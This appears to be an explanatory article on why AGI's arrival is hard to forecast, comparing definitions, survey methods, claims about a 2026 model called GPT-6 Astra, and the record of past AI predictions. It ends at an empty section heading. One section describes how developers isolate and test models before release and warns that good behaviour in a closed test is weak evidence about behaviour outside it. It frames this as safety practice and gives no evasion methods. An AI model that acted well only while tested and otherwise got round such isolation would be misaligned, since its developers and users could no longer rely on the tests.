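# Why the arrival and form of artificial general intelligence are hard to predict, and how developers isolate and test systems before release

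## What is being predicted, and why would anyone isolate it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, unlike a program that only plays chess. The field has no agreed precise definition, but IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes it in everyday terms as technology that can match human abilities at most tasks. People who work on AI use "timeline" to mean the date at which they expect AGI to arrive. The heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they expect it within a few years, while other informed people say it will take decades.

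No one can say with confidence how such a system will work or behave, either. Cautious developers respond by isolating a new system (limiting what it can reach and who can use it) and testing it before others may rely on it. Forecasting and isolation belong together because developers learn much of what a system can do only after they have built it, though writers usually treat them as separate subjects.

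### Four definitions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that could do all the work would count even if no firm bought it. On a plain reading, "every task" includes plumbing and surgery, but Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents exclude physical work when asked about "tasks" and include it when asked about "occupations".

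The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, puts its questions to a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). Under the definition in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform the professional at the 90th percentile (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of the job.
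- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

This definition excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, whereas HLMI must be cheaper. A footnote to the same publication defines AGI differently, as a system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That raises the human standard from very good to best, but relaxes "every occupation" to most tasks.

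Metaculus, a website where members of the public enter probabilities for future events, uses lists of exams instead. The question it now labels "weakly general AI" appeared earlier as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It has four criteria, which a single unified system must meet:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with it and try to tell it from a person, at the level of the old Loebner Silver Prize;
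- score 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, short sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

The harder Metaculus question concerns the "first general AI system". *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarizes its criteria: a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges try to identify the machine; high accuracy on a wide-ranging multiple-choice test; 90% on interview-level programming problems; and robotic assembly of a 1:8 scale model car. The car task sets this question apart from most discussion of AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by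 a careers charity, finds the list both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of the field, so a system that could do most remote jobs might still fail to assemble the car. It is too loose because it includes nothing about long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all the criteria and still be unable to do most of those jobs.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has mostly stopped using the term "AGI". The main early milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the "automated coder", an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The test is a thought experiment in which the company, as it is today, loses all its human programmers and the AI can use 5% of its computing power. If work goes as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI, the AI has reached the milestone. This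 definition is far narrower than the others, and the group chose it because automated coding would speed up AI research.

These four are a sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, lists eight families of definition. Language models drafted most of the study's prose under the researchers' direction. Its entry for HLMI reads "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", an older wording that sets a much lower bar than the one Grace and colleagues used, so "HLMI" can refer to two different events.

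### Has it already arrived?

OpenAI launched a model named GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a news conference that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". In the same post he credited the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems on which OpenAI had trained Astra, according to The Free Press Journal's *AGI Has Arrived*. Both men have a commercial interest in such claims, but a more serious problem, identified in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), is that neither specified a definition or a test.

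Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of current AI methods, objected on the day of the launch. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he accepted reports of a genuine advance but doubted that it would carry over to open-ended work in the real world. He pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024, and said he knew of no AI that had yet managed one. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that, after Huang's post, Marcus allowed that Astra might meet one or two. He and Brundage drew up the list themselves, and it has no official standing. His complaint about method is harder to dismiss. He says that announcing AGI without first defining it "muddies" the debate, as quoted in Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

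ARC Prize, a non-profit that publishes puzzle-like games for testing AI, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra nearly completed the newest set of games under one of two test conditions and generally needed fewer moves than people did, so it met the efficiency half of that definition within these games. Yet *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life.

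Applying the four definitions to Astra makes the disagreement easier to understand. On a plain reading, Astra falls short of HLMI. OpenAI advertises its strengths in programming, research, computer use, science and office work, but none of these would enable it to wire a new house, which is one of the tasks in the survey by Grace and colleagues. For the same reason, it cannot meet the harder Metaculus question until somebody connects it to a robot and it builds the car. It could well pass the weaker Metaculus question, however. OpenAI reports 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so Astra should easily reach the SAT threshold, though only OpenAI could confirm that the training data met the limit on SAT exams. The pronoun puzzles should be easy too, and Astra's success at unfamiliar games makes success at *Montezuma's Revenge* plausible. A formal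 pass would still need a demonstration of all four parts or a credible statement from OpenAI. The launch results do not settle the other two definitions, because a high score in mathematics is poor evidence about every desk job in the economy, and only a developer could test the effect of removing its programmers.

Huang's answers in one interview show that whether AGI has arrived depends on how it is defined. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman defined it as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang answered that AGI had been achieved. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, records his reasoning: "You said a billion," and "you didn't say forever." On that reasoning, an AI that built a briefly popular app could qualify. But Huang put the chance that 100,000 such agents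 would build Nvidia at zero, so the same systems would fail a definition that required building a company like Nvidia.

Some people prefer to look for economic consequences rather than debate the label "AGI". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a view among economists that if AI were about to set off explosive growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Markets barely reacted to Huang's announcement. That is evidence of what investors expect of the economy, but it doesn't show what Astra can do.

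### What a forecast is

A serious forecast of AGI is a probability spread over years. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of July 2032 for the harder question, meaning the community thought arrival equally likely before and after that month. A quarter of the probability lay before 28 November 2027 and another quarter after December 2041, including 1.4% after 2199. The later quartile is more than nine years from the median and the earlier one less than five, because AGI cannot arrive before the forecast date but could be delayed indefinitely.

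A headline that gives only the median omits most of this information. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published a forecast for the automated coder whose median was also the middle of 2032. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would still not exist by 2085, though he has since moved his dates earlier. Reporting only the two medians would suggest agreement between forecasts of quite different events and hide the chance Lifland gave to a wait of more than half a century.

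Surveys build such curves from a few points. Grace and colleagues took three points from each respondent, each pairing a year with a probability, then fitted a smooth curve to them and averaged the curves across respondents. The survey's median forecast is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which was 2047 for HLMI in the 2023 round.

Many forecasts are also conditional. Respondents to the HLMI question are told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so someone who fears a great war in the 2030s is supposed to leave it out. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%,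 and moves the even-odds year from 2050 to the late 2050s. This arithmetic is rough, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" clearly overstates what the panel said.

### From training to release

A model like Astra starts as an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. During pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in an immense amount of text, and software adjusts the weights after each guess to make the right answer a little more likely. The model then attempts tasks that software or people can score, such as mathematics problems and programming jobs, and software adjusts the weights again to favour whatever scored well. Brockman told an interviewer that better pre-training speeds up this later stage because the model makes fewer mistakes to begin with (R&D World, 2026). Engineers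 choose the data, tasks and scoring, but they do not write the resulting skills and habits directly and cannot simply read them from the finished weights.

The weights are a file. Whoever holds a copy and has enough computing power can run the model, which is why developers guard them.

By itself, a model turns an input into an output and stops. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, called the harness, lets it act. The model writes a command, the harness runs it in a browser or on a command line, and the result becomes the model's next input. This can go on for hundreds of steps. The harness matters a good deal. When ARC Prize tested the same model, Astra, in two different harnesses, the scores were far apart.

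A model usually goes through several stages before it reaches the public. Developers test versions of it during training and again when training ends. Their own staff may then use it for the company's code and research, which is called internal deployment. The company may next release it to selected customers, and then to everybody. After that, the company can still withdraw a model it serves from its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published, because other people have copies.

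Internal deployment gets less attention than release and may matter more. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use in products and from any measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The first AGI, under whatever definition, may also be in use for some time before outsiders hear of it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself", so early versions had already been doing consequential work inside the company. OpenAI also abandoned the planned rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, Live Science reports.

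### Why test first, and isolate meanwhile

A quarter of the forecast distribution for AGI's arrival falls before the end of 2027 and another quarter falls after 2041, so a developer cannot safely save its strictest precautions for one particular year. The dispute over Astra also suggests that AGI may arrive without agreement that it has.

Developers discover a trained system's abilities and habits by testing it, so they cannot be sure beforehand which safeguards it needs or when it will be ready for release. Testing takes time, and the system is running throughout. A developer that gives it open access to the internet, customers or the company's own infrastructure during this period has trusted it before seeing the results. Restricting access limits the harm if the system behaves unexpectedly badly. Restriction is also easier to reverse, because a developer can grant access later but cannot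 undo the theft of data or the copying of the system's weights.

None of this depends on calling the system AGI. Whether Astra counts as AGI has little bearing on whether it can break into a computer. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model well short of general intelligence could be dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion, and that several developers therefore base their precautions on particular abilities.

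However, isolation delays commercial release, and complete isolation also makes a model hard to learn about. Testers have to give an agent tools to find out how it uses them. ARC Prize would not infer general intelligence from success in closed games, and for much the same reason, good conduct in a closed test environment is weak evidence about conduct outside it.

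## How accurate have past forecasts of AI been?

Several founders of AI research expected human-level machines within a few decades, but nobody built one in that time. Forecasters in the 2020s, by contrast, have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### The early misses

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Either way, the deadline passed in the 1980s. But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so he may not have had anything like HLMI in mind. His 1957 forecast that a computer would become world chess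 champion within ten years is easier to judge. It was wrong by about thirty years.

In 1970 the magazine *Life* quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent time with the reporter, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky's own writing is fairer evidence, but it was also too optimistic. In 1967 he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good moved his date later. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. In 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person around 1994, give or take ten years.

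These men were unusually optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42%, the largest group, thought they would take longer. About three-fifths therefore expected them by 2022. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI even as a medium-term prospect. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders.

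### Ninety-five predictions and a mislabelled column

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median when a source reported the views of several experts. If somebody had predicted only a partial or superhuman AI, he used that date without adjustment. He had to use judgement to date phrases such as "during this century".

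The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but many clustered 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, including 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One popular explanation is that predicting AI in about twenty years makes a researcher's work sound relevant without the risk of being proved wrong during their career. Another theory, that people expect AI just before their own deaths, did not fit the data, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

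Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. Most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so they relied on the similarity between the two groups' predictions. That comparison was flawed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups.

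Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. Sotala argued that experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychological research suggested that this kind of expertise would be hard to acquire. That is a reasonable defence, though it leaves open whether non-experts are even worse.

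Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who had made them. Researchers working specifically on AGI placed 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of that last group's predictions were more than 75 years ahead. Each group is small, but these results do not suggest that everyone was guessing in the same way.

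The database has other weaknesses. For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's view, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions, leaving 65. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the overall median. This would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, so the earliest predictors were probably unusually optimistic. People who volunteered predictions in public also tended to name dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from 1990s mailing lists, and one man's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

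Past predictions of AI cluster modestly around twenty years ahead. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) calls the evidence for this cluster weak and finds little sign that bias is the cause. The suspicion that forecasters habitually say "about twenty years" has survived because the latest median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 2047, was 24 years away when researchers gave it in 2023. The median in the 2016 survey was 2061, and Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the change reflects evidence or this habit. Habit alone explains the change poorly, because people who always say "about twenty years" should name later dates as time passes, whereas these researchers went from 45 years ahead to 24.

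### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks. They worked in teams and could win prizes for good written reasoning. Hadshar (2023) reports their answers on AI in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. One question was when a system would meet criteria close to those of the harder Metaculus question, with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The median superforecaster answered 2060 and the median expert 2046. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 3%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

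Forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. In the tournament, superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or transform the world as deeply.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviewed the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Because the two groups did about equally well, their near-term results give no reason to prefer the forecast of 2046 to the forecast of 2060.

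A more recent review, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the conclusion that almost everyone underestimated progress suits his case, but he says he underestimated it too. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

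Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most were recruited through a newsletter and social media, had short careers in AI, and expected HLMI early. The table compares their forecasts with Todd's and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems, and the table covers only the hard ones. The 80% time horizon, measured by the testing organisation METR, is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a full year.

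| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (median, Epoch AI) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's own) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert); 23% (Todd's own) | Already 33% or 53%, depending on the source |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (public); 3.4 (experts); 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
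| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $16 billion (median, Epoch AI) | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, per Todd) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The sources disagree about how well AI did on LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives 53% by the end of that year. A reader commenting under the institute's post says the test has 15 problems, which would make the gap only three problems. The same reader notes that the four leading models had earlier solved one problem each but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2's five was less of a leap than it looked. Still, the median expert had not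 expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030.

Todd writes that most people expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute dates the reading to 8 May, and by its figures AI had passed only the public's forecast by then. Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were still higher than the reading by less than half an hour, with more than seven months to go. Superforecasters also expected slightly faster progress than experts on this question, predicting an eight-hour horizon in 2028 rather than 2030, so Todd's ranking of the groups doesn't hold on every measure.

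The 421 forecasters predicted some results accurately, which complicates the claim that nearly everyone expected AI to progress too slowly. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when they began and rose to 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Their median forecast for a year later was almost exactly right. They were also close on a set of machine-learning research problems. Their largest error was on revenue, which many seem to have assumed would double or triple each year, when it actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

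These results are also less independent than they look in a table, because a single period of fast progress would raise scores in both mathematics and programming and also help sales. The six rows therefore provide much less evidence than six unrelated forecasts would.

### The surprise in mathematics

A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences included a question about when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

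Mathematicians have not yet validated the Navier–Stokes proof, and doing so could take several years. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, the researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late. If it fails, that problem remains open, but the model may still have solved many lesser ones.

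Other forecasters expected faster progress than the surveyed researchers did, but they did not expect anything this soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave his own question about such a breakthrough a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls that "woefully off". One event cannot show that a 7% forecast was unreasonable, because about seven in every hundred events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 7% should occur. Testing calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, takes many resolved forecasts.

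### Forecasts that were too fast

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. Nobody demonstrated such a system in 2025. In May 2026, the best model METR had measured was still 80% reliable only on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, and skilled people regularly finish much longer ones. Musk's forecast was further off than Todd's "only a little" for company leaders would suggest.

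The 421 forecasters in the Epoch AI study also overestimated some results. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of small repairs to real software, but the best score was 80.9%. Some had reasoned, soundly, that companies were training models hard for this test and that scores usually rise quickly towards the maximum once they pass the midpoint. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

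Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has had none. *AI 2027*, a scenario Todd describes as especially aggressive, predicted faster progress overall than has occurred but underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

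### Why forecasters undershoot

Todd blames two mistakes for his early misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones in case the faster pace did not last. He also misjudged how low scores rise. Going from 10% to 20% is as big a step as going from 2% to 4%, because each is a doubling, but it is natural to add the same two points and expect 12%.

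Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, shows how much the second mistake can matter. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026, or about 4.3 percentage points a month. A straight line through those two scores reaches about 65% in September 2026.

A straight line eventually passes 100%, which no score can do. A logistic curve avoids this with an S shape that is slow at the bottom, steep in the middle and slow again near the top. It assumes that the odds of success, meaning the share solved divided by the share unsolved, grow by a constant factor. For Tier 4 the calculation runs as follows:

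- In July 2025 the odds were 5/95, or about 0.053.
- In May 2026 they were 48/52, or about 0.92, which is 17.5 times higher.
- Growth of 17.5 times in ten months is about 1.33 times a month, or 3.15 times in four months.
- The odds for September are therefore 0.92 × 3.15, or about 2.9, and 2.9/3.9 is 74%.

QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that month. Using a curve instead of a line reduces the error by nine points, but it is still more than twenty.

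Part of the remainder may come from a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, and Astra was tested on the corrected version. A model can lose marks for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. In the extreme case where 42% of the old Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could score on any of them, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, and the 48% of May 2026 would mean that AI had solved 83% of the sound problems. The same logistic calculation on the sound problems gives 96% for September. The true effect of the corrections was probably smaller, but nobody can separate it from a real acceleration without the same model's scores on both versions.

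Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, expected a lower score than either calculation. In a May 2026 copy of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, the median forecast for the end of the year was about 68%, compared with 78% from extending the straight line to December and 87% from extending the logistic curve. The traders gave a 57% chance that the best score would be between 60% and 80%, and a 4% chance that it would be 90% or more. They also gave a 4% chance to scores below 40%, a level that AI had already passed, so some of the prices may have been out of date.

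Simple extrapolation predicted AI progress on ForecastBench better than superforecasters, who forecast for a living, did. ForecastBench tests how well AI systems predict events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. A 70% forecast of something that then happens scores 0.09. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, with models improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line gave parity in late 2026. Superforecasters surveyed for a February 2026 report gave a median date of 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which disputes the institute's summary of their views. Later in 2026, the institute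 published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

### From test scores to dates

People who forecast benchmark scores accurately are not necessarily good at predicting when AGI will arrive. Among the 421 forecasters in the Epoch AI study, those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and those who expected it later predicted the 2025 benchmark results about equally well. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI because one of them thinks the tests leave out most of what matters. For example, the machine-learning problems in that study are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

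Armstrong and Sotala drew on research showing that experts judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right. Benchmark forecasting now meets those conditions, since new results arrive every few months and people can correct their methods, as Todd says he did by the end of 2025. But AGI will arrive at most once, and forecasters will get no feedback before then. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range political and economic questions, and that there is little evidence their skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates. The tournament's 1% forecast for AGI by 2030 cannot be scored for another four years, unless Bostrom affirms sooner that AGI has arrived.

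## Why do experts' dates lie decades apart?

In 2023, AI researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Researchers from the same pool gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. Experts often disagree by decades, but the wording of a question and the method of combining the answers can shift a date just as far.

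### From three answers to one date

Both dates come from AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI. For the 2023 round, the group wrote to every researcher it could reach who had published the year before at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Of the roughly 20,000 researchers it contacted, 2,778 replied.

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on their forecast, in one of two ways. Half get fixed probabilities and say how many years it will take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed years and say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw data and found median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-probabilities half.

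Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma curves start at zero and can have a long tail. Two numbers determine a gamma curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. The fit is close for someone who gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, because a gamma curve that passes through 50% at 20 years can reach 10% at about 5 years and 90% at about 53. Some answers fit badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cuts the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, the combined result barely changed.

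Grace and colleagues then combined the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 10%, 30% and 80%, the combined chance would be 40%. Averaging the years themselves would not work because a few people named enormous numbers, which pushed the mean answer for when HLMI would be 90% likely to about 457,000 years.

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, most recently in December 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest round, which the group published in September 2026. The table's dates for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

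| Round | Researchers | Even odds: every task (HLMI) | Even odds: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT's launch. AI Impacts had also widened its pool from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion. Both surveys also asked about 32 specific tasks. The dates by which researchers gave machines even odds of doing them moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the dates moved later. Researchers had changed their minds far more about when machines would do everything than about when they would do individual tasks, so the HLMI date may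 partly reflect the mood of the field.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median expert forecast that reached even odds between about 2040 and 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The even-odds date was ten to twenty years earlier than 2061, the other expert date available in 2016.

### The same question in different words

AI Impacts randomly assigns survey respondents to one of two questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). One asks for the probability of HLMI by given years, and the other asks for the year when it reaches given probabilities. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should hold much the same views. Yet in 2023, the group asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the group asked for years put it 17 years away. The raw answers show the same pattern: people asked for a year typically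 said the chance would reach 50% in 20 years, while people asked for a probability typically gave 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40.

In every round of the survey, experts' answers have implied later dates when they were asked how likely AGI is by fixed years than when they were asked for the years by which it reaches fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which version of the question gives more accurate answers, and they weight both equally. The well-known 2047 estimate is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

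The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger, and nobody has explained it fully. AI Impacts put the two questions to randomly chosen groups of 1,714 and 774 people. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes besides the different treatment of physical work. Only the HLMI question came with the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. (The largest group of jobs they named, with 91 answers, was computing and mathematics, which includes their own.)

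Respondents may also have been thinking about when society would let machines take over jobs. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the results, Zvi considers whether they expected people to bar AI from at least one job. If adoption counted, a permanent ban on AI in a single job, such as priest, would prevent full automation. The question told respondents to ignore adoption, but some may not have done so.

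People who cite a date from the survey usually mention only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts itself had described its headline figure as "biasedly" leaving out the occupations question.

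Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question, gives them equal weight, and takes the median of the curves instead of the mean. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the questions prevents anyone from picking the date they prefer. However, if respondents counted physical work in only one of them, they were dating two different events, and the 2073 date is not a forecast of either.

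### Averaging a divided panel

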